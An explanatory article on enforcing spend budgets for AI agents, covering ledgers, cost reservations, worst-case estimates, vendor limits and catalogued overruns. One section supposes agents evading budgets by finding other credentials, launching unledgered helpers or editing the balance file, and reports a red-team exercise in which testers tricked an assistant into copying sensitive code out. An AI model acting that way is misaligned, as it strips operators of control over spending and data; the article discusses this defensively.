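# Spend budgets for autonomous AI agents: hard limits, reservations, refunds and audit records

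## How agents spend money and how they overspend

A spend budget for an AI agent is a limit on how much money the agent may spend, together with the software that enforces it. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, reconcile accounts and research markets. Nearly every step costs money, and one run can contain thousands.

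The program works in a loop. It sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model replies with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, such as searching the web, querying a database, running code or making a payment. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or when something outside the model stops it. If the task is impossible and nothing outside intervenes, the loop can keep running.

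### What a step costs

Model providers charge for each call by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They price input tokens (what the program sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) separately, and output usually costs several times more. At illustrative prices of $3.00 per million input tokens and $15.00 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.06 + $0.03 = $0.09. Tools may add their own charges, such as a fee per search, and a payment tool can transfer any sum the account allows.

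Nine cents looks harmless, but the price of a step rises as the run goes on, because the program resends the whole history every time. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI*, a vendor's blog post, has it that by step 20 the customer has paid for the same history 20 times. That is true of the opening instructions and an exaggeration for anything added later. The exact sum is easy to write down. If the opening text has b tokens and each step adds k more, then n steps send

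total input = n·b + k·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With b = 5,000 and k = 2,000, twenty steps cost $1.44 in input and forty steps cost $5.28, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the bill by more than three and a half. Many providers discount repeated input, which flattens the curve without straightening it.

Nobody knows the exact cost of a model call before it returns. The program can count the input tokens in advance, but the model generates its reply one token at a time and may stop after ten tokens or ten thousand. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that the provider bills for but the customer may never see. In *Agent Contracts*, a proposal for formal resource limits on agents, Ye and Tan (2026) therefore split a token budget into input, reasoning and output, and treat token use as a random quantity that a system can observe only after the call.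 The token count arrives with the reply, and the program multiplies it by the price to calculate the cost.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud activity log shows a model call within minutes, but its cost takes about a day to reach the billing data. A team that watches only its billing data may not notice an agent overspending until about a day later.

### The ledger and the life of an action

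A budget check has to use the information available at the time of each decision, so the program keeps a ledger of three amounts: the limit (L), the money spent so far (S), and the money reserved for actions still in progress (R). The available balance is L − S − R.

The limit L can be hard, meaning the system refuses any action that would exceed it, or soft, meaning the system only sends a warning and lets the agent continue. Ye and Tan borrow a slightly different distinction from real-time computing, in which breaking a hard constraint ends the run and breaking a soft one lets it continue in a reduced form. With a spending limit, ending the run after the breach is too late, because the customer already owes the excess. This excess of actual spending over the hard limit is called the overshoot.

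The running example from here on is an agent with L = $10.00. It has spent nothing and is about to make its first model call. In a careful design, that call goes through five steps.

1. **Estimate.** The program works out the most the call could cost, say $0.40.
2. **Reserve.** It checks that $0.40 fits the available balance and sets the money aside, so that no other action can use it. Now R = $0.40 and the available balance is $9.60.
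3. **Record.** It writes an intent record, an audit entry that states what it is about to do and how much it has reserved.
4. **Act.** It dispatches the request. From this moment the call may cost money whatever happens on the agent's own machine.
5. **Commit or refund.** The reply shows an actual cost of $0.13. The program writes an outcome record, commits $0.13 as spending and refunds the other $0.27 to the balance. Now S = $0.13, R = $0 and the available balance is $9.87.

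A "refund" here is a transfer within the ledger, and the provider doesn't return any money. If the program had cancelled the call before sending it, the full $0.40 would have gone back to the balance.

Late in the run, at S = $9.70, the program refuses the same call because the available balance is $0.30 and the estimate is still $0.40. The call would probably have cost $0.13, so the hard limit leaves a little money unspent. A system that checks only past spending would overspend instead. At S = $9.95 the total is still below $10.00, so the system would allow a call that turns out to cost $0.40 and end with an overshoot of $0.35.

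*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared ways of limiting spending by reproducing a known runaway loop under a cap of $0.0054, using live models from three providers. Step limits performed worst because they restrict the number of calls but not the price of each one. Khan reports an overshoot as high as 1,395 percent of the cap on the most verbose model. Tools that tracked dollars but checked the total after each reply allowed one call too many. The version that reserved money before each call never exceeded the cap. Khan wrote that version, which is a reason for some caution, but a four-line counter using the same estimates did equally well in a separate single-agent test, so reserving money before the call seems to matter more than the choice of tool.

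### A catalogue of overruns

Most of Khan's paper is a catalogue of cases in which agents spent more than their operators intended, or in which the software gave operators no way to prevent it. The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 open-source projects, covering 2023 to April 2026. Khan classes 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun. The other 47 are supplementary: 28 in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases.

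Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and either offered a budget or token setting or had a bug report whose title mentioned runaway cost. Khan then searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates, requiring each to contain a stated loss or a measured jump in tokens, a specific mechanism of failure, or a maintainer's admission of the wider problem.

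The 110 entries fall into eight groups by mechanism. The largest, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which an agent keeps retrying a failed step and each attempt costs money. Another 22 involve poor cost visibility, where the software miscounted spending or failed to show it. A history that grows with each step accounts for 13, and frameworks with no working budget feature account for 12. Another 11 involve sub-agent fan-out, in which an agent hands parts of its task to other agents and their combined spending escapes the limit. The remaining 25 fall into three groups, one of which covers images and other media that inflate a prompt. In one case, a single image overflowed the model's context, the text it can take in at once, 31 times over.

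A second rater, who had not seen Khan's labels, coded the entries again. Khan reports the result as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters agreed on the type of case in 101 of 113 codings, or 89 percent. Chance alone would have produced about 35 percent agreement, so κ was high, at 0.837. Agreement on the mechanism was weaker (κ = 0.44). The raters reliably identified poor cost visibility (0.78) and media costs (0.65) but did not reliably separate the other mechanisms. For example, a retry loop with a growing history fits two of them. The count of 22 rows for poor visibility is therefore more reliable than the count of 27 for retry loops, and the ranking of mechanisms is only approximate.

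The 0.837 agreement score applies only to the four labels the raters chose among (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request). It does not cover Khan's division into 63 confirmed incidents and 47 others, which is a separate editorial grouping that no single column of the published data reproduces. The hardest distinction was between an unfixed bug and a feature request, which is close to the distinction between an incident and a wish for a budget. Another reader using different rules could change the count of 63 by several cases.

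Khan chose projects partly because they had budget problems and searched them with words that describe such problems, so the catalogue shows that the failure recurs across independently built software but not how often agents overspend. Estimating that rate would require the number of runs that ended without trouble, which bug reports don't record. The catalogue also excludes closed-source products. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects also grew over those years, and Khan draws no trend from the increase.

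To check whether searching for cost words had skewed the catalogue, Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for those words and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval runs from 40 to 77 percent, and only one person coded the reports. Still, the result suggests that the catalogue is not just a product of its search terms. It measures the share of projects with qualifying reports, not the share of runs affected.

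Most of the sums in the catalogue are modest. The largest is about $2,150, which one user spent unintentionally. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, but only after someone had lost money to them.

### Two large losses

Much larger figures circulate, and two come up again and again. They do not deserve equal trust.

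The better-founded case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) headlined a news story about the report *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the case at length in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, on the blog of a company that runs its own agents. According to Churchill, a global financial-services firm had an agent reconciling irregularities in its accounting ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept attempting corrections, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

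That works out to more than four calls a second at roughly $3.33 each, compared with nine cents for the call worked out earlier. Churchill does not say why the calls were so expensive. At that price, a $10.00 limit would have covered about three of them. A billing dashboard that lags by a day could not have helped, because the run ended long before its cost would have appeared.

The second story is the $47,000 loop, which opens Ye and Tan's paper. In their account, a team deployed four research agents in late 2025, and two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the invoice arrived. Their only source is an article on the website TechStartups, which they credit to T. Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, an entry in a collection of case summaries, attributes the story to a company called GetOnStack.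 In that version, the $47,000 is the cost of four weeks, including the eleven days of the loop. GetOnStack has since begun building a platform for running agents safely, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

The details also fit together poorly. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a first-person version by Data Party THU that appears to be a repost, describes the team watching its weekly bill climb from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. For the total to reach $47,000, the second and third weeks must have cost about $28,500 together. If the bill rose every week, the second week alone cost more than $10,000, an eightyfold jump that a team watching its bill would hardly miss. This version also contradicts the claim that the team discovered the cost on an invoice. It is entirely plausible that two agents stuck in conversation could lose money,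 and Khan's catalogue has smaller losses from loops, but the $47,000 figure rests on the company's word.

### Accident, evasion and theft

Both stories describe accidents, as do the typical entries in Khan's catalogue. Accidents are the easiest kind of overspending for a budget to stop, because the agent doesn't try to get past the limit. Checking a correct ledger before every paid action is enough to prevent them.

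An agent that works around its limits is harder to contain, and it need not be malicious. A system built to finish its task may treat a refusal as an error to get past, and look for a second set of credentials, start a helper program that the ledger does not cover, or edit the file that holds the balance. Telling the model its budget is a weak safeguard. Ye and Tan cite research in which language models often exceeded a token budget in their instructions when the budget was tight. The agent's access matters more. The accounting agent in the Mandiant case could write directly to the firm's billing databases, and an agent with that kind of access to its own ledger could get around its limit by changing the balance.

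The third danger is an outside attacker, who has two routes. One is to steer the agent itself. Pogorelec describes a Mandiant exercise in which testers convinced a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an account the testers controlled. If an attacker steers an agent into spending, the calls still pass through the ledger, and the budget caps the loss even though it cannot detect a malicious purpose.

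The other route is to steal the key that identifies the customer to the model provider and use it directly. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Mandiant and Google's threat analysts have warned about such thefts, with fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, puts the largest bills at up to $1 million and adds that the thieves resell the access. Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware wrote about a Google Cloud customer who had set a budget of $7 and woke to a bill of about $18,000. An attacker had found a forgotten public key and used it to send 60,000 requests, and the charges also exceeded a $1,400 spending cap. A ledger inside the customer's agent would not have recorded those requests, because the agent didn't make them.

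## Deciding what the limit covers and where it is enforced

The thief in the Google Cloud case avoided any check inside the customer's software by going straight to the provider. Every budget has gaps, because it leaves out some costs and some routes to the provider bypass it. The size of these gaps depends on the limit's unit, its scope (whose spending it adds up, and over what period) and where in the system requests are refused.

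### Dollars, tokens, calls or minutes

An operator can limit dollars, tokens, calls or time, but only a dollar limit caps the bill directly. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a million tokens cost $3.00 if all are input and $15.00 if all are output. A time limit can also allow a large bill. The accounting agent in the Mandiant case ran up about $50,000 in under an hour, so at an even pace it would have spent more than $8,000 before reaching a ten-minute limit.

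A limit on the number of calls caps the bill if the operator works out the most each call can cost. The agent with L = $10.00 and a worst case of $0.40 per call can safely make 25 calls. If the calls cost only $0.13 each, it stops after spending $3.25, with about two-thirds of its budget unused. If somebody later moves the agent to a more expensive model and leaves the limit at 25 calls, it can spend more than $10.00.

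Limits in the other units are still useful alongside a dollar limit. Docker's manual *Budget* describes a feature of its agent software that lets an operator combine a cost limit with limits on tokens and working time. Only the agents' turns count as working time, so time spent waiting for the user doesn't use up the allowance. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends a separate cap on tool calls because each call costs money twice, once for the tool and again when the model reads the result.

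A dollar limit needs a price for everything it counts. Docker's software counts a model with no known price as zero and displays a warning. Anthropic's approach is safer for the agents it hosts. According to *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), the company refuses to start a budgeted session if any model the session might use lacks a public price. It also counts usage at list price even when the customer has a discount, so the limit takes effect when the actual charges reach it or earlier.

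Anthropic's budget covers only model tokens. If the $10.00 agent can also buy things, a token budget will not limit its purchases, so the operator needs a ledger that includes them.

### From one call to a whole account

A limit can cover one call, one run, one agent across many runs, a team or an entire account. AWS recommends using several limits at once. A limit on each cycle of the agent's loop catches a single runaway cycle, a limit on each task catches excessive total work on one request, and a daily limit catches usage that stays high.

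The usual control, according to Microsoft in a post about a cost-control system called TokenOps, is a monthly cap on a key or a team. Such a cap does not limit what a single run can spend. Suppose a team has a cap of $3,000 a month and has spent $100 when one run goes wrong. That run can spend the remaining $2,900, or 290 times the $10.00 it should have had, without exceeding the cap. The cap then stops every other agent on the team until the next month. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives much the same reason for budgeting each run, which is that a project limit does not help decide whether one task can afford its next request. Microsoft also argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway because the total is known only after the run has finished, but this overstates the delay in some current products, which can cut off spending within minutes.

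A run's budget also has to cover the sub-agents it starts. Under Docker's rules, agents that share a named budget spend from a single allowance, because if each had its own copy, a run could multiply its allowance by starting more sub-agents. Microsoft's developers made that mistake in a test system that ran a research agent and a summarising agent in separate processes. Each process kept its own count against a $2 limit, so together the two agents could spend $4 while every check passed. The developers fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger.

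A spending limit can reset sooner than expected. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, keeps a spending total for each session, but the total expires after an hour by default, according to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*. An agent that pauses for longer than that has its full budget again when it resumes. Docker keeps its counters only in memory, so a restart sets them to zero even if the agent resumes an old conversation.

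### Five places to put the check

The prompt is the weakest place to enforce a limit, because the model can exceed the limit just by carrying on. An operator can tell the model its budget, and Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a refined version that gives the model a running countdown of the tokens left for its task. Anthropic calls the countdown a soft hint, which the model may overrun to finish an action. The countdown also differs from the bill. In Anthropic's worked example, three requests use 19,000 tokens of the budget, with each token counted once. But the program resends the history with each request, so it sends about 20,800 tokens and receives 15,000, which together are nearly twice the number counted against the budget. A budget that is plainly too small can make the model decline the task or stop early. Used with a hard limit, the countdown helps an agent finish tidily before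 reaching that limit.

A tool that reports the balance only when the agent asks cannot reliably enforce a spending limit. The agent may not ask, may ignore the answer, or may skip the check because of text planted on a web page. Even if the agent obeys, the check doesn't reserve money for the action that follows. AWS advises operators to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop, where a manipulated prompt cannot switch them off. Microsoft keeps models out of enforcement altogether, reasoning that an agent should not decide whether to stop itself.

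Ordinary code around the agent can enforce the limit. The model may request another call, but the code decides whether to send it. OpenAI gives the example of a support ticket with a budget of $0.02. The first reply costs $0.01 and the second could cost up to $0.0146, so the program refuses to send the second request. It does this before the request incurs any charge, and it already has the information about which run is spending. However, the check only limits calls that pass through it. A developer can accidentally add a second route to the provider that bypasses the check, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may find the provider's key and use it directly.

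A gateway is a separate service that receives model requests and forwards them to the providers. If only the gateway holds the providers' keys, the agent has no other way to reach a model. Zuplo (2026), which sells such a gateway, enforces team limits outside the settings that an application's owner controls, so the owner cannot disable the limits. Most gateways add up the cost after each call.

A gateway's weak point is identifying which session or user a call belongs to. LiteLLM recognises a session by an ID that the caller sends. It can reject calls with no ID, but a program that creates a new ID for every call gets a fresh session budget each time, and only a second limit on its key or team would cap its spending. *Spend limits*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a similar system in which applications can label their own calls. Where users log in through Cloudflare's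 access service, Cloudflare attaches the verified user ID itself. LiteLLM's sessions and Cloudflare's labels can group requests into runs if every caller labels its requests correctly, although Microsoft maintains that gateways handle each request in isolation and cannot do this.

The provider's own limit is the hardest to get around, because the provider can refuse any request on the account, including one from a thief with a valid key. Khan rates these limits above anything the customer's software can do, but points out that they usually cannot give each agent its own budget or add up spending across several providers. Anthropic's session budget can give each agent its own budget, but only for agents that Anthropic hosts.

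Account limits can also be slow to take effect. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit because it takes time to spread through OpenAI's systems. Google Cloud's caps for AI services take effect "within minutes", according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). At the rate of spending in the Mandiant case, a five-minute delay would cost more than $4,000.

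Khan recommends combining the two kinds of limit, with the provider's limit capping total spending and a budget for each agent within it. In the running example, the code around the agent would enforce the $10.00 limit, and the account would have a larger monthly limit that also covers spending through stolen keys and forgotten routes.

### How current products differ

Vendors added many of these limits during 2026. *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) announced Cloudflare's limits on 5 June. Anthropic's guide to session budgets followed on 23 July, and Google Cloud's caps followed on 28 July. AWS introduced project limits in September, at first for a small number of customers.

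| Product | What one limit covers | When it takes effect | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | One session, under an ID from the caller | Before the next call, using the cost of completed calls | Refuses further calls |
| Cloudflare | Any mix of model, provider and label, over a chosen period | Before the next request, but a burst can exceed the limit | Refuses requests or switches to a cheaper model |
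| Docker | One session with all its agents, or a named group of them | Between turns | Ends the run |
| Anthropic, as Avilla describes it | One hosted session, including sub-agents | Between model requests | Pauses the session |
| OpenAI | One project or organisation, per month | After a short delay | Refuses requests |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project, per month | Within minutes for AI services | Blocks new use of the service |
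| AWS | One project, per month, with a minimum of $20 | When usage reaches the limit | Pauses the whole project |

Cloudflare describes its limits as eventually consistent. It records each request's cost after the request completes, which means many simultaneous requests can all pass the check before it adds any of their costs to the total.

The cloud companies also differ in who pays for the excess. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* makes the customer responsible for charges that build up before the cap takes effect, and advises setting the cap slightly below the true maximum. AWS describes its limit as the most a customer will pay for the project in a month, before tax, and refers to usage that it did not charge for, which suggests that it absorbs the excess. But the $20 minimum on the AWS limit is too high for the $10.00 limit in the running example.

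### Five set-ups and one retry loop

Most of the products in the table act only after spending has passed the limit. Khan tested the effect by running a known retry loop under a cap of $0.02, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 30 runs for each of six set-ups. Three used the step limits built into popular agent frameworks: 20 steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI and four turns in AutoGen. A fourth added a cost counter to LangGraph, and a fifth sent the calls through LiteLLM with a budget. All five exceeded the cap in every run. The sixth, Khan's own software, reserved the estimated cost before each call and never exceeded the cap.

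The step limits failed, as in Khan's test with the lower cap, because they count steps without accounting for what each one costs, and the frameworks don't check whether the total fits the budget. Four turns fit within $0.02 only if they average half a cent or less, and 20 steps only if they average a tenth of a cent or less.

The LangGraph counter and LiteLLM did track dollars, but they added each call's cost only after the reply, which again allowed one call too many.

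The score of 30 out of 30 means that these set-ups went over the limit every time, but it doesn't measure by how much. When calls run one at a time and spending is checked after each, the overshoot is at most the cost of one call. That is a large share of a $0.02 cap, but no more than 4 percent of the budget for the $10.00 agent, whose calls cost at most $0.40. The vendors' own examples vary similarly. In LiteLLM's, a session stopped at $5.0032 against a limit of $5.00, while Anthropic's demonstration reached $0.12 against $0.10. When the overshoot is a few cents of model use, many operators could set the limit slightly lower to allow for it. But a single action by a payment tool can equal or exceed the whole budget, and only a check before dispatch will stop it.

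The 30 runs are also far from independent. Khan set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to 0, so the runs of each set-up were almost identical. Khan therefore suggests treating each set-up as roughly one observation. The result demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how often ordinary agents overspend. For more varied evidence, Khan ran 160 further trials with two models at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. In those trials, the reserving version never broke the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

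### Whether a hard cap should be the default

Customers have to set all the limits in the table themselves. OpenAI also assigns every organisation a monthly usage limit, but it can be far above what the customer means to spend. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that a service that charges by use should stop at a set amount unless the customer ticks a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for anything beyond it. A warning email is not enough, because the service can go on spending while the customer sleeps.

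A default allowance can be far higher than a customer needs. *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a customer who spent around $200 a month on an account with an allowance of $200,000. A former developer at the customer's company abused one of the keys and used 108 million tokens. The customer found a way to set notifications but no way to set a hard limit. OpenAI has since added a hard limit, which customers have to turn on.

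The main objection to a cap is that it can take down a live service. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), an article written before AWS offered spending limits, lists this as the first drawback and the difficulty of choosing the right amount as the second. AWS designed its limits for experiments, learning and test projects, and recommends them for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. The minimum limit starts at $20 and rises with a project's likely spending, so that ordinary variation is unlikely to trigger a pause.

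Google Cloud's cap deletes nothing, but AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days after the pause. One of the optional controls that act before the limit can also delete a customer's fine-tuned model, which the customer must then train again.

Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This isn't based on a survey, and a shop that takes in more than $10,000 on a busy afternoon might well choose the bill.

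Much of the disagreement about hard defaults goes away once the limit's scope is clear. A cap on an entire account stops paying customers' requests along with the runaway agent, so the owner needs a way to opt out. A $10.00 cap on one run can stop only that run, and the worst result is usually an unfinished task. The case for a hard default is therefore much stronger for runs than for accounts. The choice is unusually important for Anthropic's session budgets, because an operator who starts a session without a budget cannot add one later.

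### Stopping, degrading or asking

When a run reaches its limit, Docker ends it, names the setting that caused the stop and offers no prompt to continue, so anyone who wants to spend more has to edit the configuration. LiteLLM, Cloudflare and OpenAI return error 429, "Too Many Requests", which OpenAI also uses when a customer sends requests too quickly. A program that waits and retries after every 429 may keep retrying a request that will be refused until next month. OpenAI's error includes a more specific code, which the program should check before retrying.

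A system can also switch to a cheaper model or slow down before it stops. Cloudflare lets an operator send requests to a cheaper model once the main model's budget runs out, so that a hard cap "won't kill your engineers' workflow". The cheaper model still costs money, so the operator also needs a limit on the combined spending of both models. AWS recommends slowing requests as a daily budget runs low, which suits heavy but legitimate traffic, and keeping cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

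When spending reaches about 80 percent of the budget, or $8.00 in the running example, Microsoft's TokenOps moves the agent to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer with what it already has. It halts the run if spending reaches the cap. It can also halt the run if the next call might exceed the remaining budget, or if the agent takes too many steps or keeps repeating itself without progress. Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, average spending per run fell from $0.068 with no controls to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft did not measure whether the answers were right, so some of the saving may have come from worse work.

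Asking a person works best if the agent can wait without losing anything. Anthropic pauses the session and keeps its files and conversation. It can also notify a supervisor, either a person or another program, who decides whether to raise the limit. In Avilla's demonstration, a research agent paused at its $0.10 limit before it had written anything. After the limit was raised to $5.00, the agent resumed from where it had stopped and finished the report for a total of $1.83.

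Approval to spend past a limit should set a new limit. On Google Cloud, a customer who lifts a cap after it takes effect, but doesn't raise the amount, switches the cap off for the rest of the month. Lifting it to finish one task therefore also removes the limit on every later request to that service that month.

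## Estimating the most an action could cost

A program that checks the budget before dispatching an action has to compare the available balance with an upper bound on the action's cost, because the actual cost is not yet known. If every action costs no more than the amount reserved for it, and spending plus reservations never exceeds the limit, then spending alone cannot exceed the limit.

Reserving the average cost of a call does not guarantee that spending stays within the limit. Suppose the agent with the $10.00 budget reserved $0.13 for each call because its calls usually cost that much. At S = $9.85, it would have $0.15 available and would send another call. If that call cost $0.40, total spending would reach $10.25.

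### The worst-case formula

A program can bound the cost of a model call because it can count the input tokens before sending them and can attach an output cap, the largest number of tokens the model may generate. Then

worst case = input tokens × dearest input price + output cap × output price

The formula uses the highest input price because providers charge several prices for input. A provider may store the processed opening of a prompt in a cache for later calls to reuse. Reading from the cache is cheap, but writing to it can cost more than ordinary input. A reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, puts cache writes at 1.25 times the ordinary input price for GPT-5.6 and later models. The program cannot predict how much of the input the provider will charge at each price, so it prices every input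 token as a cache write.

The $0.40 estimate in the running example can come from this formula. If ordinary input costs $3.00 per million tokens, cache writes cost 1.25 times as much, or $3.75. The program limits each request to 26,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, which gives $0.0975 + $0.30 = $0.3975, and the program rounds this up to $0.40. A reply of about 2,200 tokens brings the actual cost to $0.13. Nearly all of the difference comes from output tokens that the cap allowed but the model didn't use.

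OpenAI's support-ticket example, from August 2026, shows the whole calculation. OpenAI invented the prices: per million tokens, $4.00 for ordinary input, $2.00 for cached input, $8.00 for cache writes and $20.00 for output. The ticket has a budget of $0.02, the request contains 1,200 input tokens and the output cap is 250, so the worst case is

(1,200 × $8.00 + 250 × $20.00) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

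The program reserves that amount and sends the request. The reply reports 300 ordinary input tokens, 400 cached, 500 written to the cache and 200 output tokens:

(300 × $4.00 + 400 × $2.00 + 500 × $8.00 + 200 × $20.00) / 1,000,000 = $0.0100

The other $0.0046 goes back to the balance. Of that, $0.0036 was reserved because the estimate priced all the input as cache writes, and $0.0010 was for 50 output tokens the model did not use. A second request of the same size again needs $0.0146 reserved, but only $0.01 remains, so the program refuses to send it. If the second call had also cost $0.01, the ticket would have finished exactly on budget.

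The formula covers one request and one reply. If a software library automatically resends a failed request twice, the provider may charge for three calls although the reservation covers only one, so OpenAI's program will not run unless automatic retries are off. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can also return several replies to one request, according to OpenAI's help page on output length. A program that uses this option should multiply the output part of the estimate by the number of replies.

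### Four assumptions behind the bound

Khan gives a proof that reserving in this way keeps spending within the cap. The proof depends on four main assumptions:

- The estimate covers all the input that the provider bills.
- The provider bills no more output than the cap allows.
- The provider's usage reports are truthful.
- Prices stay the same for the whole session.

The estimate is too low if the provider bills for input that the program did not count. According to OpenAI's help page on tokens, a count of the plain text can miss message structure, tool descriptions, images and files. OpenAI's counting service accepts the complete request, but the count is only reliable if the program then sends exactly the same content. Even then, the count can be wrong if the provider adds its own text after the request arrives or changes how its models split text into tokens.

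Khan's default method estimates the token count from the request's length in bytes, without using a counting service, and applies a safety margin. For Anthropic's models the margin is 2.0, which leaves little room because the worst under-count Khan observed, on nested tool descriptions, was by a factor of 1.88. With the margin, the estimates never fell short in Khan's tests. A Python version with a cruder estimate reserved too little and overspent on models from Anthropic and Groq.

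A billing error can push a charge above the estimated maximum even when the token count is exact. In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a customer describes a request with 4,583 input tokens. The usage report listed 3,945 as read from the cache and 4,580 as written to it, so most of the input appeared in both categories. Anyone billed for both would have paid more than if every input token had been charged once at the highest rate. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf called this a bug, said OpenAI had fixed it and promised refunds.

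### Reasoning tokens and the output cap

Khan excludes reasoning models from the proof because, Khan says, providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap does not limit. Khan estimates that there are 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and lists OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking, Gemini's thinking models and DeepSeek-R1 as affected.

OpenAI's documentation contradicts this for its own models. According to its guide to reasoning models, which covers releases up to GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning, visible text and hidden formatting all count towards the cap. The program does have to use the right setting. Atty, in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, explained for OpenAI that max_tokens had meant both the number of tokens generated and the number returned. Those numbers differed with o1, so OpenAI introduced max_completion_tokens,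 which limits everything generated. The newer Responses interface calls this setting max_output_tokens.

The guide covers only OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's extended thinking, Gemini or DeepSeek-R1, it is safest to assume that Khan is right until the provider's documentation and a capped test call show otherwise. Khan advises limiting the reasoning of such models with the provider's setting and adding that limit to the reservation. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15.00 per million adds about $0.015 to each call's reservation. Khan warns that first guesses at this allowance have been wrong by a factor of ten.

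A tight cap can also waste money on a reasoning model, because if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. At $15.00 per million tokens, that costs $0.375, which is almost the whole $0.40 reservation before counting any input. In OpenAI's pro mode, the model does more work for each answer and OpenAI bills all of it, so an operator should test the cap in that mode before relying on it.

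A token cap may stop the model without limiting the bill. In *Gpt-5.6*, a forum thread from July 2026, a user, Ben_B, describes asking GPT-5.6 for single chess moves. One call used 21,064 reasoning tokens and returned a four-character answer, but the usage report showed 466,818 output tokens, and Ben_B's bill matched the inflated figures. Another user tried a cap of 16,384. The model stopped after exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens, but the report showed 273,250 output tokens. The two users worked out that the counter was adding the running total again after each block of about 512 reasoning tokens. Ben_B estimated that calls that should have cost about $36 had cost about $320.

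Their explanation also fits a more extreme case. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a customer reports paying about $250 for one call with a cap of 128,000 tokens. A call that reasons all the way to that cap produces 250 blocks, and adding the running total after each gives

512 × (1 + 2 + … + 250) ≈ 16.1 million tokens

The customer says that OpenAI billed 16 million tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price at the time, $30 per million, the cap should have limited the output charge to $3.84. These are customers' accounts, but they agree so closely that coincidence seems unlikely. OpenAI's support staff passed Ben_B's case to a specialist team but had not confirmed a cause or a fix in the thread by early August.

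Customers have made similar complaints about other models. In *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls*, a customer had capped calls to GPT-5.2 at 300 tokens but found two calls of about 128,000 tokens each on the usage export, with no explanation. A Google staff member wrote in *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026) that the company was correcting overcharges and had reproduced a fault that let them exceed customers' billing caps. A customer's estimate cannot prevent such a charge. The customer's program can only stop after the first bad reply, as OpenAI's example program does.

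### Usage reports and prices

An under-reported cost is harder to notice than an inflated one. The program refunds the difference between the reservation and the reported cost, so a report that is too low releases money the customer has already spent. Khan simulated this with 1,000 recorded pairs of reservations and costs. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overshoot was 13.9 percent. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 137.9 percent on average. Correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced these figures to 593 sessions and 22.9 percent.

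Khan cites four bug reports from one agent project, Pydantic AI, about missing or wrong usage figures. If a program cancels a reply partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. In *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results*, a customer describes being billed $212.40 for batches that reported no output tokens. A program that never refunds anything does not need accurate reports, as Khan points out, but it uses up its budget at the worst-case rate.

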